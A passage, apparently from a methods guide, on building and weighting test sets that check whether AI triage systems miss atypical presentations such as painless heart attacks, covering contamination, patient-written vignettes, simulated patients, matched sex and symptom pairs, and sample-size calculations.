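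Even those are unlikely to resemble the cases that doctors miss most often. As Chouayfati and colleagues note, case reports exist because the case was rare, atypical or hard to diagnose. Doctors write them to teach colleagues something new, and editors have little reason to publish what readers already know. A journal might accept a report of a heart attack whose only symptom was earache, but probably not one of a heart attack in a breathless woman of 80, however often emergency departments send such patients home. Doctors also cannot report missed diagnoses that nobody ever discovers.

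The 25 graded vignettes of Shikino and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they all concern common diseases. They are based on real patients and were published in a Japanese journal's special issue on atypical presentations. Each includes the doctors' first, mistaken diagnosis and the final one. When the two graders disagreed, a third physician helped settle the grade.

| Grade | Cases | Example | Diagnosis among ChatGPT's first five |
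|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (closest to typical) | 6 | Asthma in a woman of 40 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | Heart attack without ST elevation in a woman of 55 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | Adrenal insufficiency in a man of 60 | 1 |
| 4 (markedly atypical) | 6 | Torn aorta in a man of 60 | 1 |

(The paper's list of individual cases shows five successes in grade 1, not four, which would also match its overall total of 11.)

The scores are now only of historical interest, but the grades are worth copying with clearer definitions. Shikino and colleagues describe only the two ends of the scale, so other physicians might grade the middle cases differently. They also measured how well two physicians agreed on whether ChatGPT's answers were right, but not how well the graders agreed on the grades. An evaluator can make the scale easier to reproduce by stating which features must be absent for each grade. For heart attacks, grade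 3 might mean no pain or pressure in the chest, arm, neck or jaw.

### Cases the model has already seen

Shikino and colleagues tested ChatGPT one week after the journal published the cases, so it almost certainly had not been trained on them. The reports in CUPCase had been public for years, and Perets and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been trained on them. This problem is known as contamination, and it means a model may recall an answer from training instead of working it out. The model could then appear to handle atypical presentations well when it has only memorized some well-known cases.

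One way to look for contamination is to compare a model's scores on cases published before and after its training cutoff. According to *LiveClin* (2026), GPT-5 scored as high as 45% on older cases and nearly 10 percentage points lower on newer ones. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models did worse on cases from after their cutoff than on the whole set, though the largest drop was only about 4%. The whole set includes the newer cases, so this comparison understates the difference between older and newer cases. Memorisation isn't the only possible cause of these drops, since newer cases may be harder or may depend on medical knowledge the model has not learned.

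The experiment in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) isolates the effect of memorisation. The researchers published 30% of their cases in June 2026 and kept the other 70% private. They then deliberately contaminated two systems, giving one the public cases and expert answers alongside each question and training the other on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. An evaluator who splits a test set this way can check for the same gap in commercial systems.

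Changing the age and a few numbers in a published case is probably weak protection, because the unusual combination of symptoms remains. It is safer to use unpublished cases, keep most of them private and replace any that leak.

### Online posts by people seeking advice

For *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024) took cases from a Reddit forum where people ask physicians medical questions. They collected 8,794 posts from two weeks in June 2023 and removed duplicates and long posts, which left 5,388. They drew posts at random and excluded those that did not fit, such as posts from people who had already seen a doctor about the symptoms. They set a quota for each kind of symptom to match the mix of complaints that people enter into symptom-checking apps, and filled the quotas with 45 vignettes after reading 526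 posts. They corrected typing errors and converted units but otherwise kept the original wording. Two physicians agreed on how urgently each person needed care.

Kopka and colleagues compared the results with those for the 45 traditional vignettes from 2015:

| Who judged the urgency | Correct on traditional vignettes | Correct on posts |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| Symptom-checking apps | 48.9% | 67.8% |
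| Five language models | 57.8% | 67.6% |

The choice of vignettes also changed which app looked best. Of 12 apps, the one that came first on the traditional vignettes came seventh on the posts, while the British health service's 111 app rose from eighth to joint first.

This method measures everyday performance better but reveals little about missed emergencies. The quotas allowed one post about chest pain, and the reported percentages imply that only two of the 45 posts described an emergency. Kopka and colleagues acknowledge that the set may lack atypical cases.

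Another difficulty is that nobody knows what illnesses the Reddit posters had. If a post described a heart attack without chest pain and both physicians mistook it for a mild chest infection, an AI system would score well by making the same mistake. Posts are therefore more useful for learning how people word their symptoms than for supplying atypical cases.

The wording of a case matters a good deal. Breda and colleagues report that Google's Gemini included the right diagnosis among its first five for 91.5% of short symptom-checker vignettes and 81.6% of difficult case reports from the New England Journal of Medicine, but only 72.6% of cases in which laypeople described their own symptoms in conversation. The illnesses in the three sets also differed, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

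An evaluator who took typical cases from textbook vignettes and atypical ones from patients' own accounts might therefore find a 19-point gap that had nothing to do with atypical symptoms. Both kinds of case should come from the same source, or at least be equally clear. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* compared the technical quality of its typical and atypical images and found it similar, so image quality is unlikely to explain why the models did worse on unusual anatomy.

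### Cases written by experts and by language models

Experts can write the cases that a test set lacks. If the audit finds no case of a man over 75 with a painless heart attack, a cardiologist can write one in an afternoon. Kopka and colleagues consider written vignettes the better choice for testing a specific question, such as whether an added symptom changes the answer.

The main risk is that the writer, knowing the diagnosis, may choose details that point to it. Experts also tend to use clinical terms. One of the 2015 vignettes mentions "worsening dyspnea" and "purulent sputum", which few patients would type into an app. Writers can avoid some of this by working from the words of real patients.

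Physicians' time is expensive, so test builders increasingly use a language model to draft cases, which people then check. *LiveClin* reports that this costs less than having people write everything and produces harder questions. However, harder questions are not necessarily more atypical. A model that invents patients without guidance may not produce the kinds of cases the test needs.

In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) compared the share of men and women in AI-generated cases of 15 cardiovascular conditions with American national data. They wrote ten versions of a request for a short case and submitted each version 100 times per condition to both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, producing 15,000 cases from each model.

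GPT-4 produced too many men for 14 of the 15 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. GPT-4o produced too many men for 11 conditions, by an average of 19 points, and too many women for the other four. For heart attacks, 93% of GPT-4o's patients were men, compared with about 61% of real patients. At that rate, 500 heart attack cases from GPT-4o would include about 37 women, instead of the 195 expected from the real proportion.

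Both models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. An evaluator can also avoid this error by specifying the patient's sex in every request. But Krieger and colleagues compared only the numbers of men and women, and a model could get that balance right and still give nearly every patient crushing chest pain. The request should therefore also specify the age, the main symptom and which expected features are absent. A physician then has to check that the combination is plausible.

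### Simulated patients

Simulation separates the medical facts from the writing. A program chooses the facts according to rules, and a language model only puts them into words. Auger and Scott (2026), in *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, applied this to headache, which doctors diagnose mostly from what the patient tells them. They produced each transcript as follows:

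1. The program picks one of 33 diagnoses, from migraine to meningitis, each about equally often.
2. It chooses facts that satisfy the official criteria for that diagnosis. A hypnic headache, which wakes people from sleep, has to last between 15 minutes and four hours, so the program picks a duration in that range. It fills in the remaining details at random from plausible values.
3. It gives the patient a way of talking, based on seven traits that include memory, command of English and a tendency to play symptoms down or exaggerate them.
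4. It decides how much of the history to include: 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. A full history covers 40 features.
5. A simulated doctor asks questions from a fixed script, leaving out those about the missing facts. A small language model writes the patient's replies, and another checks that they match the facts.

Auger and Scott then put seven questions about each transcript to GPT-5.2 and to GPT-5-mini, a smaller model reportedly used in public health tools. Seven of the diagnoses were emergencies that threaten life or sight. For these, Auger and Scott classed as unsafe advice to wait for a routine appointment or to manage at home.

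| Result | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis on the list, full history | 97.5% | 84.9% |
| Unsafe advice in emergencies, full history | 7.0% | 9.3% |
| Unsafe advice in emergencies, 20% of the history | 42.9% | 54.8% |

The rates in the last row are hard to interpret. A transcript at that level contains about eight of the 40 features, plus a statement that the neurological examination was normal. If nobody asked whether the headache came on suddenly, a bleed around the brain can look much like a migraine. The models also had to choose one of four levels of urgency and could not ask for more information. Some of the 54.8% are probably emergencies that no doctor could have recognised from the transcript.

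Auger and Scott reply that a careful doctor with little information becomes more cautious. Their other results support the criticism of the models. When asked about brain scans and lumbar punctures (which sample the fluid around the spinal cord), the models could answer that they had too little information to decide, but GPT-5.2 did so only 13.8% of the time when given 20% of the history. They also report that both models, when given little information, advised against a lumbar puncture in every relevant case of bleeding around the brain, although the percentages suggest that this result is based on three patients at most.

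GPT-5.2 gave unsafe advice in 19 of 81 emergencies in women (23.5%) and 4 of 55 in men (7.3%). Auger and Scott report an odds ratio of 3.2, but that is the ratio of the two percentages. The odds ratio is about 3.9. GPT-5-mini showed a smaller difference in the same direction, which could be due to chance. The program created every patient separately, so the women and men also differed in their diagnoses and in which facts were missing. These differences may explain part of the gap, and matched pairs would remove them.

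A more basic limit of the design for atypical cases is that every simulated patient meets the official criteria, and so has the features that define the diagnosis. The patients vary in how they talk, in incidental details and in how much they are asked, but much less in how closely they match the textbook description. Removing facts from a case does not make it atypical either, since a symptom nobody mentions may still be present.

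Heart attacks are better suited to simulation in this respect. Their definition depends on a blood test and evidence of poor blood supply, so a program can create a painless heart attack that still meets the definition. But the program would need data on which symptoms occur together. Kopka and colleagues warn that varying features independently destroys the natural connections between them. For example, chest pain and breathlessness suggest a heart attack at age 85 but more often a panic attack at 20.

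Auger and Scott keep their transcripts and the program's exact settings private to prevent contamination, but this makes it hard for other researchers to check how realistic the patients are.

### Turning one missed heart attack into a test case

Suppose a search of linked records finds the 80-year-old woman. She came to the emergency department on a Tuesday and went home with antibiotics. On Friday an ambulance brought her back, and doctors diagnosed a heart attack. Her troponin was already falling and her ECG suggested damage several days old, so the physician reviewing the file concludes that she was probably having the heart attack on Tuesday. (All these details are invented.)

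The test case should contain only what someone could have known when she arrived on Tuesday. Wu and colleagues used this rule to rewrite their histories. They kept the patient's story and any results from earlier illnesses, and removed the tests, diagnoses and treatment of the current one. Applied to her file, the rule gives these decisions:

| Item in the file | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
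| Aged 80, diabetes, high blood pressure | Keep | Known on arrival |
| Nurse, Tuesday: "short of breath since yesterday, washed out" | Keep | The patient's own words |
| Doctor, Tuesday: no pain, pressure or tightness in the chest | Keep | She could have said so on arrival |
| Pulse, temperature and oxygen level, Tuesday | Keep only for a system used in hospital | Someone at home may not know them |
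| Chest X-ray, Tuesday: faint shadow | Remove, or supply if the system requests it | The result came after she arrived |
| "Chest infection", antibiotics | Remove | The doctor's mistaken conclusion could mislead the system |
| Daughter, Friday: her mother was sweating on Monday night | Supply only if the system asks | True on Tuesday, but nobody had asked |
| ECG, troponin and diagnosis, Friday | Remove | Learned later, and needed for the reference answer |

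For a system that advises people at home, the finished vignette could read:

> I'm 80 and I've been short of breath since yesterday. I feel washed out. I don't have any pain, pressure or tightness in my chest. I have diabetes and high blood pressure.

A second person should then check the histories for leaks, including hints of hindsight such as the word "initially". Wu and colleagues had a language model rewrite their histories and found that it sometimes reported removing a sentence that was still there, so they added a program that searched every history for test results, diagnoses and treatments. If a language model does the rewriting, it should not be one of the models being tested. Wu and colleagues used Qwen 3.8 27B, which then had the highest average score of the ten models they tested. It may be the best of the ten, or it may have benefited from being given histories in its own wording.

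The reference answer is immediate emergency care, including an ECG. Two physicians who have not seen the rest of the file should check this answer. If they don't think of a heart attack, the evaluator should not discard the case for that reason alone, since another doctor has already missed it. The evaluator should ask them whether the facts available on Tuesday justified an urgent ECG. If they still say no after discussing it, the evaluator should leave the case out because the reference answer depends on hindsight.

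The evaluator removes dates and places to protect the woman's privacy and can change her age to 81, which keeps her in the same stratum. Symptoms and medical history should stay as they are unless a physician confirms that a change would not affect the answer.

The file still lacks an ECG because nobody recorded one on Tuesday, but a system used in hospital may request one. In the test by Wu and colleagues, requesting a test that the doctors never ordered adds to the system's costs and returns no result. Here the request should count as the right decision, because the department missed her heart attack by not recording an ECG.

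## Building matched pairs: changing the symptoms, not only the patient's sex

Suppose an AI system reads the vignette about the 80-year-old woman and tells her to see her doctor next week. The evaluator knows the system missed her heart attack, but not why. It may rate the same symptoms as less urgent in a woman, or in an old person, or it may miss any heart attack without chest pain. A matched pair can separate these explanations. The evaluator changes one feature of the case, keeps everything else the same and compares the two answers.

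The usual matched-pair test is a fairness test, which changes the patient's sex or age and keeps the symptoms the same. It shows whether a system treats people with the same symptoms equally. It can't show whether the system misses diagnoses more often in women than in men, because that also depends on which symptoms women have.

### What researchers find when they swap the patient's sex

*ChatGPT Exhibits Gender and Racial Biases in Acute Coronary Syndrome Management* (Zhang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested such swaps in heart disease and reported differences by both sex and race in an early version of ChatGPT. In the clearest recent example, *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models the same description of a patient with two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. Only the last sentence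 varied. It stated the patient's age and, in six of the seven versions, their sex. Each model answered each version 30 times, giving 630 answers in total. The table shows how often the models sent the patient to an emergency room.

| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
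| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Wong attributes this to the models substituting a different diagnosis. For young women, they tended to name idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure around the brain with no tumour or other visible cause, which mostly affects women of childbearing age. They then recommended a doctor's appointment. For men, they were more likely to suggest a possible tumour, which calls for an immediate scan. Wong argues that the symptoms need urgent care either way, because idiopathic intracranial hypertension can cause permanent blindness.

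The substituted diagnosis probably explains part of the gap, but not all of it. Claude named the condition for 87% of the 38-year-old women but sent all of them to an emergency room. Gemini mentioned a possible mass in 87% of its answers about 25-year-old women and sent none of them. Wong had no clinicians judge the case, so the study shows that the models were inconsistent but not which answers were wrong. Thirty answers to one text show how consistently a model responds to that text, but they don't show how it would respond to other symptoms.

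In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) used far more cases, building 9,346 pairs from emergency visits in the same Boston database as the chest pain test described earlier. Each vignette gave the patient's age, sex, complaint, vital signs, history and medicines, plus an invented first name. The second version changed only the sex and the name. Five models rated each patient's urgency from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent), and the rating differed between the two versions in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model.

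### Telling a sex effect from random variation

Those percentages overstate the effect of sex, because language models can give different answers to the same question. Young and Matthews gave Gemini 3 Flash 500 vignettes twice and found that only 0.4% of the ratings changed, but they did not repeat this check on the other four models. Random variation can also be estimated from another part of their experiment, in which they removed the name, age and sex from every pair as a possible way to reduce bias. The two versions of a pair should then be the same text, so any difference between their ratings is random.

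| Model | Rating changed after the sex swap | Rating changed with name, age and sex removed | Pairs with the woman rated less urgent, per pair with the man rated less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

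(The last column refers to the sex swap.) For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, the swap changed at most slightly more ratings than removing the details did. The comparison is rough, because a model's ratings may be less consistent when it has less information. But DeepSeek's rating also changed in 9.9% of pairs when Young and Matthews replaced the name with another of the same sex and race.

The direction of the changes is better evidence. Random changes should favour men and women about equally, and DeepSeek's did when the details were missing or only the name changed. After the sex swap, it rated the woman less urgent about twice as often as the man, a net disadvantage for women in about 4% of pairs. The imbalance was greatest for chest pain, where DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 of the 101 pairs in which its rating changed. Gemini rated the woman less urgent 4.83 times as often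 as the man in chest pain pairs.

Age had the opposite effect from the one Wong found. Gemini's ratio was 0.91 for patients aged 18 to 44 and 2.13 for those aged 65 and over, so the older women were at a disadvantage. The effect of a patient's sex evidently depends on the complaint, so changing the patient's sex in one vignette is a poor guide to what the same change will do in another. Young and Matthews point out that they did not link the disagreements to patients' outcomes, so they can't say how many would have caused harm.

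Random variation is an even bigger problem in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians wrote 50 vignettes in which the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. Four models, all now old, listed the five most likely diagnoses for a male and a female version of each vignette, ten times per version. Between 58% and 78% of the combined lists contained at least one diagnosis that was missing from the list for the other sex. But Tsintsiper and colleagues don't describe comparing two batches of answers to the same version, so we can't tell how much of this difference is due to sex. When they raised the setting that makes answers more random, the overlap between ChatGPT's lists for men and women fell from 76% to 50%, which suggests that chance contributed a good deal.

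Researchers can also use a swap to examine human decisions. Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual LLM Framework for Detecting Human Biases*, trained a model to imitate the triage nurses of Bordeaux University Hospital, using records of more than 150,000 admissions. When they changed only the patient's sex, the model was about 2.1% more likely to give the woman a less urgent score. This is indirect evidence that the nurses also tended to score women as less urgent.

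### Why equal treatment can still miss more women

A system could pass every one of these tests and still miss more women than men. A group's miss rate depends on how common each presentation is in the group, and on how often the system misses that presentation:

miss rate of a group = sum over presentations of (share of the group with that presentation × miss rate for that presentation)

Take the running example, in which the system misses 2% of heart attacks with chest pain and 20% of those without, whatever the patient's sex. In the American registry of Canto and colleagues, 30.7% of men and 42.0% of women had no chest pain. The miss rates are then:

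- Men: 69.3% × 2% + 30.7% × 20% = 7.5%
- Women: 58.0% × 2% + 42.0% × 20% = 9.6%

Out of 1,000 heart attacks in each group, the system misses about 20 more among the women. A sex swap finds no difference at all. It turns a woman without chest pain into a man without chest pain, and the system misses 20% of both. Because the swap holds the symptoms fixed, it can only measure the miss rate within a presentation, and the whole gap in this example comes from the shares. (One test of ChatGPT Health, discussed in a later section, found no effect of the patient's sex, and the same caution applies to it.)

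The size of the gap between the sexes depends on the share of heart attacks that occur without chest pain, and that share is disputed. The hospital summaries in *Identification of Gender Differences in Acute Myocardial Infarction Presentation and Management* give almost the same result as the registry, 7.6% for men and 9.9% for women. The gap shrinks to about 0.2 percentage points with Schmitz and colleagues' interviews in Augsburg, and disappears with the Edinburgh figures, where 93% of both sexes had chest pain. Mills and colleagues favor the interview studies, so the true gap may be small.

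The gap between age groups is probably larger, since researchers agree that older patients more often lack chest pain. In the American registry, almost a fifth of women under 45 had no chest pain. At the same miss rates, the system would miss about 5.5% of these younger women, compared with 9.6% of women of all ages. Changing only the age in a vignette, from 80 to 40, would not reveal this gap either.

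Telling the system to ignore the patient's sex, as a fairness test suggests, would not narrow this kind of gap. If the developer instead cut the miss rate for patients without chest pain from 20% to 5%, the system would miss 2.9% of men and 3.3% of women, assuming the registry's shares of men and women without chest pain. Men without chest pain would also benefit.

### Changing the presentation, then both

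To measure the effect of the missing symptom, the evaluator changes the presentation but keeps the same patient and disease. The vignette about the 80-year-old woman includes the sentence "I don't have any pain, pressure or tightness in my chest." In the matched version, that sentence becomes "I have a heavy pressure in the middle of my chest." Her breathlessness, tiredness, diabetes and high blood pressure stay the same. The reference answer is immediate emergency care in both versions, even if the system rates a heart attack as less likely without pain.

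Suppose the evaluator has 100 such pairs. The system recognises both heart attacks in 79 pairs and misses both in one. It misses only the version without pain in 19 pairs, and only the version with pain in one. Overall, it misses 2% of the heart attacks with pain and 20% of those without. The useful comparison is 19 pairs against one. If the system's answers varied only at random, the pairs with a single miss would be split about equally between the two versions, as in the ratings of Young and Matthews.

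This pair still leaves out the patient's sex, which may matter only when the pain is absent. A crossed design covers that possibility by changing both features in every combination. Each base case then has four versions. In this invented example, the system has an additional problem with women who have no chest pain:

| Patient | Miss rate with chest pressure | Miss rate without chest pain |
|---|---|---|
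| Man of 80 | 2% | 20% |
| Woman of 80 | 2% | 25% |

An evaluator who swapped the patient's sex only in vignettes with chest pressure would find nothing wrong. One who changed the symptoms only in men would find the 18-point difference but miss the extra 5 points for women. An evaluator who tests all four versions can also work out where a gap between groups comes from. If these miss rates held at every age and symptoms were as common as in the registry, the system would miss 11.7% of all women, a rate 4.1 percentage points higher than for men. About 2.1 of those points would come from the system treating the same symptoms differently in women and men (42% × 5 points). The other 2 would come from women having no pain more often than men.

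Achtari, Salihu and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Bias in AI's Perception of Cardiovascular Risk*, give a small real example of a sex effect that depends on a second feature. They described a man and a woman with the same kind of chest pain and asked GPT-4 which was more likely to have a narrowed heart artery. The women were older, so European guidelines put the two at nearly equal risk. GPT-4 chose the woman in all five scenarios. When the researchers added a psychiatric illness such as anxiety or depression, it chose the man in 14 of 25 scenarios. A test without the psychiatric cases would have missed this. However, the study used only five base scenarios, with one answer each, and the patients in each pair differed in age as well as sex.

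Each additional feature that is crossed multiplies the number of versions of a case. Three ages, two sexes and two presentations already give 12. It makes sense to cross the presentation with age and sex, where there is evidence of a problem, and to vary other features in only some of the cases.

### Keeping the altered case possible

A pair is informative only if nothing else that could affect the answer changes. Both versions should have the same disease severity, time since onset, patient history and correct action. They should also match in length, order of facts and vocabulary, since models do worse on patients' own accounts than on tidy vignettes. The evaluator should replace the sentence about chest pain with one stating that the patient has none, rather than delete it.

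Every version of the vignette should state the patient's sex, because the model may assume one if it is left out. When Tsintsiper and colleagues omitted the sex and made four models guess it, all four guessed male for every cardiology vignette. First names are best left out, since changing the name adds a second difference to the pair.

Some details do have to change, because they depend on the one the evaluator altered:

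- A patient without chest pain can't have a pain score of 8 out of 10, or have taken a tablet that eased the pain.
- A sex swap affects more than the pronouns. Guerra-Adames and colleagues also changed words for relatives and forms of address, and left out records such as those of pregnant patients, which would make no sense for a man. Young and Matthews excluded 22 of their 9,368 original cases for similar reasons.
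- A test result can mean different things in women and men. With the Edinburgh limits described earlier, a troponin of 20 is raised for a woman and normal for a man, so changing the sex could change the right answer. A value above 34 avoids the problem.
- A change of age can alter which diseases are likely, so physicians need to set the reference answer separately for each age.

Starting from a real heart attack without chest pain and writing a version with pain usually works better than the reverse. Physicians know well what a heart attack with chest pain looks like, so they can add the symptom convincingly. If they instead remove the pain from a textbook case, they may leave the patient with no reason to seek help. Two physicians, each seeing only one version, should then judge whether the patient could exist and what should happen next. If their answers differ on urgency, the evaluator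 has changed more than the presentation.

Not every disease allows such pairs. If the official definition requires a symptom, as it does for many kinds of headache, a case without that symptom would be a different disease. Pairs of images are also difficult to build, because the same patient can't provide images of two different anatomies.

### Typical and atypical anatomy in medical images

AdversarialAnatomyBench, the test set introduced in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* in December 2025, avoids this problem by using different patients. It matches 100 images of unusual anatomy with 100 images of ordinary anatomy and asks the same questions about both, such as how many kidneys are visible or which side the heart points to. The match is looser than in a rewritten vignette because the paired images differ in many ways. The gap between the two sets remained when the researchers blurred all the images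 and added noise as a further check on image quality.

They tested 25 models and gave the same questions to three medical students. On average, the models correctly answered 71% of the questions about typical anatomy and 28% of those about atypical anatomy. The students scored 91% and 83%, so the atypical images were not much harder for them.

| | Typical anatomy, correct | Atypical anatomy, correct | Bias rate |
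|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91% | 83% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 44% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 40% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81% | 26% | 69% |

The bias rate is the share of atypical images for which the model gives the answer that would be correct for ordinary anatomy. It distinguishes a model that can't read the image from one that defaults to the usual answer. When a patient's kidneys had fused into one, the models answered "two" in 96% of cases. An evaluator can calculate a similar figure for vignettes by recording how often the system attributes the symptoms of a heart attack without chest pain to their usual cause, such as a chest infection. Wong's analysis of substituted diagnoses takes a similar approach to headache.

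Giving the models more time to reason did not help with the atypical images. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 79% to 85% on typical anatomy but stayed at 43% on atypical anatomy. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet also changed little on the atypical images. Warning the models that the image might show rare anatomy raised most models' accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points. Telling them that the anatomy was probably atypical, and suggesting an atypical answer, raised GPT-5's accuracy from 44% to 95% on atypical images but lowered it from 80% to 42% on typical ones, largely because it now favored atypical answers instead of typical ones.

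The leading models in this test date from 2025, and their successors may do better. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) reports a related test, run in October 2026, on newer models that include versions of GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude 5.5. It compares answers before and after the visible sign of disease is erased, and finds that they can stay the same. This suggests that answering from expectation is still worth testing for, although erasing a sign of disease is not the same as showing unusual anatomy.

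The most useful result for triage comes from a smaller experiment in *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*. For 70 of the images, the researchers asked the models to make a decision, such as whether to refer a pregnant woman for genetic counselling, instead of asking about anatomy. GPT-5 was now right in 89% of atypical cases and only 23% of typical ones. The models tended to make the cautious choice whatever the image showed, and that choice was correct for the atypical images and wrong for the typical ones, so GPT-5's high score on atypical cases did not come from better recognition of unusual anatomy.

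Pairs of heart attack cases have the same weakness. Emergency care is the right answer to both versions, so a system that sends everyone to hospital would pass them all. Each pair therefore needs two more cases that resemble a heart attack but don't need emergency care. The same 80-year-old woman could have a mild chest infection in one and, in the other, a strained chest muscle that a physician could safely leave until the next day.

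## Deciding how many cases to include and how to weight them

Crossing the symptoms with the patient's sex and adding two harmless look-alikes turns each base case into six test items, so a test set can contain hundreds of items but describe only a few dozen patients. The evaluator has to decide how many different cases to include in each stratum and how much weight to give each stratum in an overall miss rate.

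### Copying real frequencies or oversampling rare cases

One option is to match the frequencies found among real patients. If 10% of heart attacks occur without chest pain, 40 of 400 heart attack cases would lack it. The share of cases the AI misses then estimates its overall miss rate without any weighting, but rare groups contain few cases. In an example from *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, a random sample of 511 people from a study of kidney injury would include about 370 white patients, 40 Black patients and 13 Asian patients. The paper concerns samples for building prediction models, but a test set drawn this way would have the same problem.

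The alternative is to oversample the rare strata, for example by taking 200 cases with chest pain and 200 without. This lowers the standard error of the miss rate estimated for the rare strata. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because of the chance selection of cases. About 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value. For a miss rate p measured on n different cases, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The table compares the two plans using the running example's miss rates of 2% and 20%, assuming that 10% of heart attacks occur without chest pain.

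| Plan | Cases with and without chest pain | Standard error, overall miss rate | Standard error, miss rate without chest pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy real frequencies | 360 and 40 | 0.9 points | 6.3 points |
| Oversample | 200 and 200 | 0.9 points | 2.8 points |

Oversampling patients without chest pain more than halves the uncertainty about their miss rate and leaves the overall figure about as precise as before. The reason to oversample a rare stratum is to learn its miss rate, since oversampling rarely makes the overall figure much more precise. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) found that, on a collection of student essays, the statistically best allocation reduced the variance by less than 3% compared with proportional sampling.

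With equal numbers of cases in each stratum, however, the simple average no longer reflects the miss rate among real patients. The system in the running example would miss 4 of the 200 cases with chest pain and 40 of the 200 without, which is 11% of the test set, but it would miss only 3.8% of cases among real patients. The evaluator therefore has to weight the strata before reporting any overall figure.

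The American regulator, the FDA, has a similar concern. According to a summary by DiMe, a digital medicine society, the FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) advises developers of software that detects disease in medical images to stress-test it on enriched data but avoid overrepresenting certain subsets. Weighting lets an evaluator use enriched data without distorting the average.

### Calculating the weighted miss rate

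Each stratum's weight, W, is its share of heart attacks among the people who will use the system. The weights add up to 1. If p is the miss rate in a stratum and n is the number of different cases in it, then:

overall miss rate = sum over strata of W × p

variance = sum over strata of W² × p(1 − p) / n

The standard error is the square root of the variance. Suppose 35% of heart attacks occur without chest pain, as in the American registry described earlier, and the test has 200 cases in each stratum:

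- Overall miss rate: 0.65 × 2% + 0.35 × 20% = 8.3%
- Variance: 0.65² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 200 + 0.35² × 0.20 × 0.80 / 200 = 0.000139
- Standard error: √0.000139 = 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points

The original test set of 500 cases gave 2.9% for the same system because only 25 cases (5%) lacked chest pain, and the simple average implicitly weighted those cases at 5%.

*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a simulated test of this approach on a program that classifies text by topic. The researchers drew 60 items from each of ten strata, weighted the results to represent the whole population, and repeated this 1,000 times. The variance of the estimated sensitivity was almost three times smaller than with random sampling, which picks up few of the rare items that matter.

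### Reporting a range when the weights are disputed

The interview studies described earlier found that only 7% to 14% of heart attack patients had no chest pain. With a share of 10% instead of 35%, the overall miss rate is 0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 20% = 3.8%. This is less than half the rate with a 35% share, even though the system and the test results are the same.

| Share without chest pain | Basis for the share | Overall miss rate | Standard error |
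|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | Edinburgh interviews | 3.3% | 0.9 points |
| 10% | Rounded figure within the range of the interview studies | 3.8% | 0.9 points |
| 24% | Danish emergency and helpline calls | 6.3% | 1.0 points |
| 35% | American registry | 8.3% | 1.2 points |

A bigger test set would not narrow the range of 3.8% to 8.3% for the overall miss rate, although 2,000 cases in each stratum would reduce the standard error at a 35% share to 0.4 points. An evaluator should report the range and the share that produces each end of it. The report should also give the separate miss rates of 2% and 20%, so that a hospital with its own data can apply its own weights.

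*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) is a useful example. Its main results weight every conversation equally, but the researchers also recalculated them with equal weight for each component benchmark, and again after removing each benchmark in turn. If a conclusion stays the same after such changes, readers need not worry much about the exact weights.

### How many cases a stratum needs

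The number of cases needed depends on what the evaluator wants to establish. Suppose the aim is to show that a system misses fewer than 5% of heart attacks in a stratum. If its true miss rate were 5%, it would catch the heart attack in all n different cases with probability 0.95ⁿ. That probability first drops below 5% at n = 59, so 59 cases without a miss rule out a miss rate of 5% with 95% confidence.

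When a system misses none of n cases, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

| Different cases, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |

The evaluator needs more cases to exclude a miss rate of 5% if the AI misses any of them: 93 with one miss and 124 with two. The evaluator should fix the number of cases beforehand, because adding cases until the result looks good makes the bound on the miss rate too optimistic.

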